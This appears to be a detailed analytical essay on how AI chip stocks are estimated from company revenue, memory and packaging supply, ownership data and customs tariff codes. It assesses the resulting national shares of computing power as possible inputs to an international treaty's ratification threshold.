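The ranges for one chip model in a single quarter are fairly wide. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives a sample entry for A100s sold in the first quarter of 2022, with an estimate of 147,645 chips and a range from 23% below that to 30% above it.

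Price is the hardest input to estimate because Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs 38% more than the eight chips alone. An analyst who divided revenue that includes server sales by the price of a bare chip would therefore count too many chips. Epoch allows for this by widening its price ranges and setting some of them slightly higher.

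In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave sales figures that allow a rare check of this method. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. He counted each Blackwell as two because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the usual count is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total is only 2% below Huang's, but it includes fewer of the faster Blackwells, so the shortfall in H100e is about 7%.

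That is a good result for an estimate built from press reports, but the Hopper comparison is weaker than it looks because Epoch's estimate partly reflects Huang's figure. According to its changelog, Epoch fixed a code error in January 2026 and found that the corrected model gave more Hoppers than Huang had disclosed. It then raised its price assumptions slightly, which lowered the estimate. The Blackwell estimate still differs from Huang's figure by 15%.

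### A worked example: the H20

Revenue can give a national figure when a company makes a chip for one country. Nvidia made the H20 for China and sold it there from early 2024 until April 2025. Epoch AI assumes that H20s made up 13% of Nvidia's compute revenue in the first of the two periods below. In the second, H20 sales were $4.6 billion.

| Period | H20 revenue | Price per chip | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
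| February 2024 to January 2025 | 13% of $102.3 billion = $13.3 billion | $12,200 | 1,090,000 |
| February to April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 |
| Total | $17.9 billion | | 1,494,000 |

At about 0.15 H100e each, 1.49 million H20s come to about 223,000 H100e. This is so close to ChinaTalk's count that ChinaTalk probably used the same inputs, in which case the match does not confirm the estimate. Reuters provides better support, reporting in February 2025 that analysts put 2024 shipments at about a million chips, worth over $12 billion.

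The result depends heavily on the assumed price of an H20, which Epoch puts at $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025. China would have bought about 1.24 million H20s at the highest prices and about 1.79 million at the lowest, equivalent in computing power to 186,000 to 268,000 H100e.

The 13% is also uncertain because it comes from China's share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue, which relies on the same country figures that were so inaccurate for Singapore. If the true share was 10%, China received about 250,000 fewer chips. Epoch AI also mentions about $500 million in H20 sales to a customer outside China, which would be around 44,000 chips.

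Epoch AI estimates from a $1.9 billion write-down that Nvidia was left with 600,000 to 700,000 more H20s when the US government began requiring a licence. These chips had brought in no revenue, so the calculation correctly leaves them out of China's stock. Game Industry Library reports that by October 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s sold under licence. That is equivalent to about 4,400 chips.

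This approach does not work for the B200, which Nvidia sells to customers in dozens of countries. There is also little new Chinese revenue to apply it to. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no data-centre compute sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Chips that China makes itself are harder to count, because Huawei makes most of them. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000. Epoch AI uses 800,000, equal to 530,000 H100e (range 450,000 to 620,000). The Commerce Department's figure would give less than 160,000 H100e, far below that range. Epoch suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely in China and left out those with processor dies from TSMC. If Epoch is wrong, its estimate of Chinese production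 is several times too high.

### Checking the count against memory and packaging

Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and few companies supply either. TSMC does most of the packaging, on silicon wafers. Sales estimates that imply more memory or packaging than the industry produced must be too high. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this check among the purposes of a third dataset, AI Chip Components, which covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025.

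Epoch AI starts from its estimates of chips sold and adds chips that companies made but had not sold, such as the leftover H20s. It moves the total back by about eight weeks, since suppliers make the parts before anyone sells the chip. It then works out how many packaging wafers the chips required:

**packaging wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share that survive packaging)**

For memory, it multiplies the number of chips by the gigabytes in each and the price per gigabyte, then allows for losses in the same way. Finally, it compares the results with total supply, which it estimates from suppliers' revenue and trade reports.

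In 2025 the four companies' chips needed about 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging and 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Both figures are below 100%, so the sales estimates are consistent with the available supply. The estimates are also unlikely to be 20% too low, because making that many more chips in the same proportions would have required more packaging and memory than existed. The check is weaker at detecting estimates that are too high, because a lower count would leave more packaging and memory for other companies. The supply of processor wafers doesn't provide a useful check, since AI chips used only about 10% of the most advanced wafers.

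Other analysts get similar results. JP Morgan put Nvidia's packaging use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch's 187,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips in 2025, at 96,000 wafers compared with 81,000, perhaps because JP Morgan includes other Broadcom customers. But the supply figures are also estimates, and analysts in this field read many of the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a figure from TSMC would be.

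The check leaves out Huawei and Cambricon, but the unexplained remainder gives some evidence of Chinese production. The four American companies accounted for only 64% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024, and 85% in the next quarter. Chinese companies had reportedly stockpiled the memory before US restrictions on selling it to China took effect between the two quarters. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million memory stacks in December 2024 alone. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so that would be enough for 1.75 million chips, which gives some idea of how many Huawei could have built if it had enough processors.

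### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners data divides the world total among companies. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch combines Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. It concludes that in 2025 Microsoft bought about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre products by value, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. It then raises these companies' chip counts by 3–6%, because big buyers probably pay less per chip.

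The share of revenue attributed to hyperscalers depends on how Nvidia defines the category. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers", which its finance chief described as its top five cloud and internet customers, provided slightly over 50% of data-centre revenue. Epoch put their combined share at 53%. Later in 2026 Nvidia began to publish a regular split by type of customer and recalculated earlier quarters. The new table gives a hyperscale share of 68% for the same quarter, presumably because the category now includes more companies. The difference between 53% and 68% is about $9 billion in one quarter, so anyone who takes the new figure as the five companies' share could attribute many other companies' chips to them.

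The estimate for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, is much tighter because CoreWeave publishes more data. It reported having 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI used the power draw of each chip model to estimate that CoreWeave owned 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, give or take about 3%. As a check, Epoch calculated that the installed chips should have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

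None of this shows where the chips are, which Epoch AI describes as outside the project's scope. The uncertainty is large enough to matter for a treaty. The five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. If a tenth of that is abroad, other countries host about 1.4 million H100e of it, not far below ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for all computing power in China. If a fifth is abroad, the part in the United States falls to 57% of the world total. If a treaty needed 60% to enter into force, the United States might then be unable to bring it into force alone, depending on how many chips other owners keep there.

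The ownership data is even less useful for most other countries. About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips belongs to owners that Epoch does not list separately, and these probably include the owners of much of the computing power in France, Canada and Britain. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that foreign governments support, but does not divide the figure by country. China's stock is easier to estimate, because Epoch treats Chinese buyers as one group and most of their chips are probably in China. Epoch counts smuggled chips separately, since they do not appear in Nvidia's Chinese revenue.

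Sorting chips by owner can also introduce errors. Until April 2026, Epoch AI counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again in the remainder for unlisted owners. Correcting this removed about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's changelog.

### Chips that companies design for themselves

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, about 5 million H100 equivalents. Almost 4 million of that is in its own TPUs. Until 2026 Google kept all of its TPUs and rented out time on them, so it had no TPU sales to report.

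The nearest thing to a sale is Google's payment to Broadcom, which helps design the chips and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom's AI revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion. It said that custom chips made up roughly 65% of this, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google. Since there is no market price for a TPU, Epoch adds up the cost of its parts and then applies Broadcom's profit margin:

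**price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)**

If the newest TPU costs Broadcom $5,000, then at a 50% margin Google pays $10,000 per chip, and its $12 billion buys 1.2 million chips. At a 65% margin, Google pays about $14,300 and gets 840,000. Both margins are within Epoch's range. The mix of models affects the count even more, because an older TPU costs Google about $4,100 and the newest about $12,000. The same $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of the older chips or 1 million of the newest.

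In January 2026 Epoch revised its assumptions about margins and the mix of TPU models. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power by 36%, because the new mix contained more of the faster models. Epoch's current range for Google's TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. The width of that range equals about 7% of the world's AI computing power.

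Amazon designs its Trainium chips through a subsidiary, so Epoch AI could not start from revenue. It first used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two large data centres Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2s. It assumed that this was about half of Amazon's total, which gave 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that the total was just over 1.4 million. Epoch's first estimate was almost 80% too high, an error of roughly 700,000 H100e.

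An estimate based on packaging would have been closer. A year earlier, Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging plans to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 million Trainium2s in 2025. You et al. thought this looked too low, but adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch now assigns to 2024 brings the total to 1.4 million.

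## Tariff codes that mix AI chips with other goods

Unlike most company accounts, customs statistics give a country for every import and export. But they sort goods by tariff code, and the codes that cover AI chips also cover laptop processors, gaming cards and ordinary servers. Anyone estimating how many accelerators entered France in March, for example, has to start from totals that include these other goods.

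### What the codes cover

Nearly every country classifies traded goods under the Harmonized System (HS), which the World Customs Organization maintains. An HS code has six digits. The first two give a chapter (84 is machinery), the first four a heading (8471 is computers) and all six a subheading (8471.50 is processing units for computers). Countries can add their own digits, and the United States uses ten in total. Customs offices publish monthly totals for each code and partner country, usually with a value and a quantity or weight.

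Because the national digits differ, six digits is as far as anyone can compare countries. An accelerator can fall under at least four of these six-digit codes:

| Code | Scope | AI hardware it can contain | Other goods it can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers, as chips | A packaged GPU | Phone and laptop processors, controllers for cars and washing machines |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | An accelerator on a card | PC motherboards, gaming graphics cards |
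| 8471.80 | Other computer units | A board carrying eight GPUs | Various plug-in computer units |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers, trays and whole racks | Ordinary servers, some small motherboards |

OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the first code, 8542.31, as a proxy for AI chips, but most of the imports recorded under it must be other processors, or the same chips crossing several borders. World imports under the code came to $304 billion in 2023, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $115 billion in the year to January 2025, when the AI boom was much further along.

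US customs rulings show that the server code covers a mix of goods. Importers can ask US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) how to classify a product, and the agency publishes its answers. *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) places Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 18 trays with four GPUs in each, in 8471.50.0150, as the importer had proposed. Three days later, *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026) put a general-purpose Dell server in the same ten-digit code. In July, CBP added a motherboard for a very small PC in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026).

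One "unit" in the American figures can be 72 data-centre GPUs, with the computing power of about 180 H100s, or a circuit board for desktop use, because even the full ten-digit tariff code does not distinguish between them.

### How a chip changes code on the way

An article's HS code depends on its form when it crosses the border, so an accelerator's code changes as manufacturers build it into larger products. A packaged GPU falls under 8542.31. A GPU on a card usually counts as a computer part, under 8473.30. Nvidia's eight-GPU HGX baseboard falls under 8471.80, and a finished server containing the GPUs falls under 8471.50.

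That sequence comes mostly from *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a 2026 note by de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, economists at the US Federal Reserve. They found that the only US code with "GPU" in its description, the ten-digit 8542.31.0040, shows far fewer imports than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. The code is therefore a poor guide to US imports of GPUs. They think the gap is probably because GPUs tend to arrive already built into cards and servers.

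Small differences in assembly can change a product's tariff code. In *The tariff classification and country of origin of a motherboard from Taiwan* (2021), U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) classified an ordinary PC motherboard as a part, under 8473.30. The small motherboard from July 2026 was classified as a processing unit, apparently because its processor was already mounted. AI products can also arrive without their AI chips. *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) concerns an accelerator unit imported without processors or memory, which the importer would install later. The importer proposed the code for printed circuit assemblies, but CBP chose another code within 8473.30, so the statistics for that code include accelerator units imported without their processors.

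The trays of the GB300 rack enter Mexico under the six-digit code 8471.50 and leave for the United States, as part of a rack, under the same code. This avoids one source of confusion, but the quantities are useless because 18 trays enter as 18 units and the finished rack leaves as one.

Customs offices also disagree with each other. The monthly data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* set American and Taiwanese records of the same trade side by side. Adding up January to July 2025 gives:

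| Code | US record of imports from Taiwan | Taiwanese record of exports to the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $27.6 billion | $19.1 billion |
| 8471.80 | $8.8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| 8473.30 | $23.0 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Total | $59.4 billion | $61.5 billion |

The totals differ by less than 4%, but the figures for 8471.80 differ almost fourfold. OEC BotMarket uses 8471.80 as its code for servers, so its estimate of this trade would be $33 billion using Taiwan's records and $9 billion using America's.

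### Why licence data and customs data do not line up

No HS code matches an export-control number, because export-control numbers depend on performance and HS codes depend on form and function. Licences therefore cannot be compared directly with shipments. An H20 and an H100 mounted in the same kind of server share an HS code, though only the H100 is fast enough for 3A090. Hardware under 3A090 and 4A090 is also spread across all four codes in the table, among goods that mostly need no licence.

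The US government could distinguish AI chips from other goods with the same tariff code in shipments leaving American territory, because exporters of controlled goods enter both the tariff code and the export-control classification number on the same declaration. The published trade figures include only the tariff code.

### Finding Taiwan

Taiwan makes most AI chips, but the UN does not list it as a separate country in its trade statistics. The UN puts Taiwan's trade under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified", and in practice nearly all the trade in that category is Taiwan's. Datasets built on the UN's figures use the same label, so a search for Taiwan may find no entry. In BACI, a widely used dataset of this kind, "Other Asia" was the largest exporter of integrated circuits in 2024, with 23.9% of the world total, according to World Trade Atlas' *The Hardware Behind AI Has Several Centers*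 (2026).

Some authors relabel "Asia (Other)" as Taiwan and some don't. Miller does so in his chart of chip exporters, which lists Taiwan at $166 billion, but not in his chart of importers, which lists "Asia (Other)" at $73 billion. An analyst who knows about the problem can easily fix it, and Taiwan publishes its own detailed customs figures. But a program that downloads data for a standard list of countries can omit Taiwan, the most important exporter, without producing an error.

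### Adding codes together

De Soyres and colleagues add 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 together because customs offices disagree about which code to use. If Taiwan classifies a shipment as 8471.80 and the United States classifies it as 8471.50, the total includes it either way. They exclude 8542.31, because it covers too many other chips, and the separate code for laptops.

By this definition, world imports of AI-related goods reached $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. Their share of all goods trade rose from about 1% in 2018 to about 2% in 2025. The economists warn that the total could be too high, because the three codes include non-AI goods, or too low, because they miss AI goods classified under other codes.

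Their data allow a rough guess at how much of this trade is not AI hardware. Imports under the three codes averaged about $23 billion a month in 2022, before the AI boom, and $45 billion a month in the first half of 2025. If trade in ordinary servers and parts stayed at its 2022 level, it made up about half of the 2025 total. Some of the 2022 trade was already AI hardware, and ordinary trade may have grown or shrunk since, so the true share could be far from half.

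Import shares by country are a further reason for caution. China and Hong Kong took 26% of these imports in the first half of 2025, and the United States took 39%. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 9% of the world's AI computing power, counting only chips located in China but including those made there. The import figures cover six months rather than the accumulated stock, but that difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap. China imports large quantities of computer parts for its factories, and goods that pass through Hong Kong to the mainland can be counted twice. A treaty that used the three codes to measure AI computing power would greatly overstate China's share.

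### Sorting every code with a language model

*Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) covers a much wider range of products. Waugh gave a large language model the ten-digit codes in US trade data and information about the industries that make each product, and asked it to rate each code's relevance to building and running AI infrastructure as high, medium or low. The model made 18,364 classifications and rated 645 codes high (Horwich, 2026, *Much more than microchips*).

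Waugh found that the AI-related codes made up 23% of US goods imports in 2025. Imports under these codes had grown by 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for other goods. He estimates that the 2025 goods deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller without the AI boom.

For that purpose it makes sense to include cooling equipment, transformers and refined copper, all of which data centres need. But the 23% can easily be misread as a figure for chips. Computing hardware accounts for only about half of it, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), and that half includes memory and processors of all kinds.

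The dollar amount is also unclear. Horwich gives $379 billion for 2025, but US goods imports that year were about $3.4 trillion, and 23% of that is nearly $800 billion. The larger figure fits the growth rate better. Axios reports a 15% share in 2023, which is about $465 billion of that year's $3.1 trillion or so in imports, and 73% growth from $465 billion also gives about $800 billion.

Waugh got similar results with different wordings of the instructions and with a simpler matching method that used no language model, which is good evidence that the list of codes does not depend on one prompt. These checks cannot show how much of the trade under each code is AI hardware, because the model rates codes rather than individual shipments. If it rates 8471.50.0150 as highly relevant, the GB300 rack, the Dell server and the small motherboard all count in full. A better model would have the same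 problem, because the data lack the information needed to separate these goods.

### Filtering by value

AI hardware is expensive for its size, so analysts look for it by dividing a tariff code's recorded value by its quantity, in units or kilograms. An average too high for ordinary goods can indicate that the shipments include AI hardware.

The method has detected a real change in Mexico's trade. The US imported 9% fewer processing units from Mexico in 2025 than in 2019, but their average value was 3.5 times as high, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). In the first eight months of 2026, the number of units fell by another 24% from a year earlier, while value more than doubled. Someone looking only at unit counts would wrongly conclude that Mexico was losing server business during the server boom.

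The average value of a server can rise because prices have gone up or because the machines are bigger, and the average alone cannot separate the two. CCIA, an industry association that opposes tariffs on servers, concludes that servers have become more expensive. That explains only part of the increase if a "server" used to be a box with two ordinary processors and is now often a rack with 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *Sample Chipbook* (2026) treats the value per kilogram of South Korea's memory exports as an average selling price, which is reasonable for a fairly uniform product, but the same calculation for servers mixes changes in price with changes in what the machines contain.

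An invented example shows how much can still be recovered. Suppose a country imports 1,000 machines under 8471.50 at an average of $68,000, and ordinary servers cost $10,000. If the AI machines are eight-GPU H100 servers at $300,000, then:

**AI share of units = (68,000 − 10,000) ÷ (300,000 − 10,000) = 20%**

That makes 200 AI servers and 1,600 accelerators. If the AI machines are instead 72-GPU racks at $3 million, the share is just under 2%, which makes about 19 racks and 1,400 accelerators. The chip counts are similar, but the computing power is 1,600 H100e in the first case and about 3,500 in the second, because each newer chip is about 2.5 times as fast. To choose between the two estimates, the analyst needs manufacturers' figures on which models were on sale and at what price.

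### A tariff that defines chips by performance

In January 2026 the United States wrote a performance test into its tariff schedule. The proclamation in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) puts a 25% duty on goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 that are, or contain, a logic chip in one of two narrow bands:

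- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with a memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

The bands closely fit two products, which the White House named as the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X, according to Supply Chain Dive. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but falls outside the bands because its memory is slower, at about 3,350 gigabytes per second. The B200 also falls outside because it is too fast.

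The annex shows that customs can apply a performance test without measuring the chip. Under its rules, importers use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, so they need only a model number and a data sheet. The test also applies to a server or board that contains the chip, so it still covers chips whose tariff code changes during assembly.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* now lists nine extra codes for goods in the three codes. Covered chips that owe the duty go under 9903.79.01, and goods that fail the performance test go under 9903.79.02. The other seven are for covered chips with an exempt use, such as repairs, research or a US data centre that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI.

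Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, attributes the almost untaxed entry of $143.2 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026 to the data-centre exemption. The tariff's performance bands probably explain more of it. A rack of GB300s does not need the exemption, because its chips are too fast to fall within those bands. It is declared under 9903.79.02, which also covers PC motherboards.

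These codes are therefore of little use for measuring the American stock, but they could help with China's. H200s on the approved route to China must enter the United States for testing. The proclamation does not exempt chips that will be re-exported or allow a refund of the duty when they leave. Most entries under 9903.79.01 may well be H200s bound for China. At $30,000 each, 50,000 of them would bring in $375 million of duty, so the receipts would be a useful check on how many licensed chips exporters had sent.

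The ordinary import figures will not show this breakdown, because CBP tells importers to record the value of the goods under the normal code, and the special code only determines the duty. The government would have to publish the breakdown separately.

The tariff's bands may also be widened. The proclamation asked for a review of the data-centre chip market by 1 July 2026. The review was still unpublished in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). In October, CCIA described the exemption as under review. A broader tariff that covered the newest chips would produce much better data about them as a side effect.

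### New codes for AI chips

A country could count its imports of AI chips without imposing a tariff on them. The last digits of the American codes are for statistics, and officials revise them regularly. U.S. Customs and Border Protection put the changes agreed in autumn 2025 into effect on 1 February 2026. Officials could split 8471.50.0150 into machines with and without a chip above some TPP. They could also require importers to report the number of such chips in each machine, much as importers of many clothes already report two quantities, such as dozens and kilograms.

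A TPP threshold of 4,800, where the strictest part of 3A090 starts, would bring Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, into the new code. A second test for memory bandwidth, as in the January tariff, would exclude it. Descriptions based on a chip's purpose are more likely to lead to court disputes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Cryptocurrency Mining Chips Not Excluded from China Tariffs, CIT Rules* describes a dispute over whether mining boards qualified for a tariff exclusion for boards with graphics functions. The court decided that they did not, because the mining boards cannot put an image on a screen. Many data-centre GPUs would raise the same question.

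National codes would not change other countries' figures. The obvious precedent for a treaty is hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the refrigerant gases that governments agreed to phase down in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. At the time, the HS put most pure HFCs in one subheading with other chemicals. The 2022 edition gave them their own subheadings, some for a single gas and others for a few related gases, and added a heading for mixtures.

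The Kigali limits are similar to a limit in H100-equivalents. They are set in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a tonne of HFC-32 counts as 675 and a tonne of HFC-134a as 1,430. Separate codes let officials multiply the tonnage of each gas by the right number. A few codes for AI chips, one for each performance band, would allow a similar conversion and be much more useful than a single code for all accelerators.

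HFCs were an easier case than AI chips in two respects. A gas keeps its chemical formula, whereas a performance band that suits today's chips may be badly out of date before the next edition of the HS. The Montreal Protocol also counts only gas in bulk, not the gas already inside products such as new air conditioners. A chip treaty would have to count chips inside machines, because most accelerators cross borders that way.

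The process is also slow. The HFC codes took effect just over five years after the Kigali agreement. The next edition of the HS takes effect on 1 January 2028, but the World Customs Organization settled its contents in 2025, so a proposal made now would have to wait for the edition after that, probably in the early 2030s. At the current rate of growth, nearly all the AI computing power that exists by then will have crossed borders under earlier codes. To get customs data for a treaty's first few years, negotiators would have to persuade the main trading countries to adopt national codes with the same thresholds and the same rule for counting chips inside a server.

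## National shares of computing power estimated from customs totals

Until countries adopt separate customs codes for AI chips, analysts have to use totals that mix them with other goods. Epoch AI used such totals to estimate each country's share of the world's AI computing power. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz launched the dataset, AI Chip Imports, on 27 October 2026, and Epoch updated it on 12 November. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, and is the most direct attempt so far to estimate the figures that a treaty with a share rule would require.

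Melito and Juniewicz estimate that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, leaving about 18% for all other countries. According to 何's news report, Epoch also found that the United States took 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. The news report wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, so these two figures deserve a little more caution than the 72% and 10% in Epoch's own announcement.

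The 72% US share is a running total, while the 78% share covers only six months. At the recent growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, chips sold in the first half of 2026 make up more than a third of all computing power sold by the end of that period. If the running total ends in June 2026, the US share before 2026 must have been about 68% or 69%. If the United States kept taking 78% of new computing power, its share of the total would reach about 76% by mid-2027.

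If a treaty required ratification by countries holding 60% of the world's computing power, these shares would let the United States bring it into force alone, and no group of countries could do so without US ratification. China's ratification would be essential only if the threshold were above 90%. Negotiators who wanted to require both countries would therefore depend on the estimate for China. If its share were 7% instead of 10%, they would have to set the threshold above 93%.

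### Why China has 18% of the chips but 10% of the computing power

If both figures are right, the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere:

**(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51**

何 attributes this to China's reliance on slower models and to export controls. The two causes are linked, since the controls keep out most of the faster models. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e. Epoch's estimates imply about 0.35 H100e for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 0.77 for the newer 910C. American buyers have moved on to chips like the B200, which counts as 2.3 to 2.5 H100e.

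A country's share of the world's chips by number also depends heavily on which chips the analyst counts. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's blog post relaying figures from the market research firm IDC, reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators into China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, which implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Epoch counts only about 400,000 H20s for February to April 2025, after which the new licence requirement stopped most sales. IDC probably includes slower cards that Epoch leaves out. A million such cards would greatly increase China's share of the world's chips but add very little to its share of computing power.

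### Taiwan as the starting point

Epoch's estimate relies on the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. An Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU may end up in different countries, but both are finished in Taiwan and must pass through its customs unless they stay on the island. An analyst can therefore start with Taiwan's exports instead of searching every country's imports for AI chips.

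Starting from Taiwan's exports also limits an analyst's mistakes, because the chips assigned to all countries cannot exceed the number that left Taiwan plus those made or kept elsewhere. If the analyst assigns too many to Malaysia, some other country must have too few. A sum of import figures has no such limit, because a chip that enters three countries in turn appears in the imports of all three.

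The analyst has to add several tariff codes together, including the ordinary servers and parts they cover. For Taiwan's trade with the United States, the two countries' combined totals nearly agree, so it matters little whose records the analyst uses.

Taiwan's records give a shipment's first destination, which is usually also the final one for a rack of servers sent to the United States. But a board sent to Mexico will probably become part of a server for an American customer, and a server sent to Singapore or Hong Kong may continue to another country unchanged.

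Chips that stay in Taiwan are hard to count from customs totals. An analyst could subtract exports from production, but both figures are very large and uncertain. If Taiwan kept two of every 100 chips it packaged, a 3% error in the export figure would be larger than its entire stock. A list of Taiwan's data centres would be better evidence than its trade figures.

#### If packaging moves to the United States

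Customs totals will become a less useful starting point if companies package many AI chips in other countries. TSMC announced in March 2025 that its expansion in Arizona would include two advanced packaging plants. A chip packaged in Arizona and installed in Texas would never cross a border, so US import figures would not include it, just as China's do not include Huawei's chips.

If 72 of every 100 units of computing power went to the United States and 10 went to China, and American plants packaged a quarter of the US total, 18 units would be missing from the trade data. The recorded US share would be 54 out of 82, or 66%, and China's would be 12%, although their true shares would still be 72% and 10%. Analysts could correct for this by adding American production, as Epoch already does for China. They would then need production figures from TSMC or its customers, which would make the method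 more like the company-based estimates.

### Following servers through Mexico

Treating a shipment's first destination as its final one would cause the largest error for Mexico. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*, reporting on a study by the bank Banamex, puts Taiwan's share of US server imports in the first half of 2026 at 36% and Mexico's at 34.5%. Mexico was ahead in the second quarter.

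The parts for these servers come largely from Taiwan. Taiwan supplied 13.4% of Mexico's imports in the year to June 2026, up from 2.1% in 2019, according to S&P Global (2026). In the same 12 months, 93.9% of Mexico's computer server exports went to the United States.

An analyst can reassign the chips using the share of Mexico's server exports that goes to the United States. Suppose Taiwan sends 100,000 accelerators directly to the United States and 90,000 to Mexico. If these are treated as final destinations, Mexico has 47% of the total. If Mexico instead exports all 90,000 inside servers, and AI servers go to the same places as other servers, about 84,500 (94%) continue to the United States and 5,500 go elsewhere. The United States then has about 97% of the total.

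The assumption that Mexico exports all of them hardly affects the US figure. If Mexico keeps 5%, the US total falls by about 4,200 chips, or 2%, but Mexico's stock rises from zero to 4,500. The same data can therefore give a good estimate for the United States but a nearly worthless one for Mexico, and likely for any other country that assembles many more AI servers than it uses.

Some chips may also enter the United States twice. Waugh found that Mexico is a key market for both US imports and exports of AI-related products, and that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in them. If an American company imports GPUs from Taiwan, sends them to a Mexican factory and brings them back in servers, US import records include them both times, so the analyst has to subtract the exports to Mexico.

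China used to present the same difficulty as Mexico, on a larger scale. It supplied 60.4% of US purchases of computer equipment in 2017, but only 2% in the first half of 2026. An AI chip that enters China today is therefore much less likely to leave in a server sold to an American customer, though the server may still be sold to a buyer in another country.

Assembly is also moving into the United States. Tom's Hardware reports that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, the Taiwanese companies that build most AI servers, are expanding their factories in both the US and Mexico. Chips for the American factories still leave Taiwan, so they still appear in customs data, but at a lower value because the rest of the server is no longer included. If eight H100s in a server cost 38% more than eight loose ones, as estimated, an analyst who used the server price to convert the value of loose chips into a chip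 count would count 28% too few.

### From dollars to computing power

To turn a recorded value into computing power, an analyst needs three more numbers:

**H100e = recorded value × share that is AI hardware ÷ price per AI chip × H100e per chip**

None of the three is in the customs data. The last two also vary so much between products that using one average for all countries would badly distort each country's share. The table shows roughly how much computing power $1 billion would buy if spent entirely on one kind of chip. It uses Epoch's prices for the H20, the H100 and the TPU, and Tom's Hardware's price of about $50,000 for the B200.

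| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | H100e for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12,200 | 0.15 | 12,000 |
| H100 | $28,500 | 1 | 35,000 |
| B200 | $50,000 | 2.4 | 48,000 |
| Google TPU | $12,000 | 2.5 | 208,000 |

A billion dollars buys four times as much computing power in B200s as in H20s. An analyst who converted all trade at the same price per H100-equivalent would therefore greatly overestimate China's share for 2024, when China was buying H20s and American companies were buying H100s.

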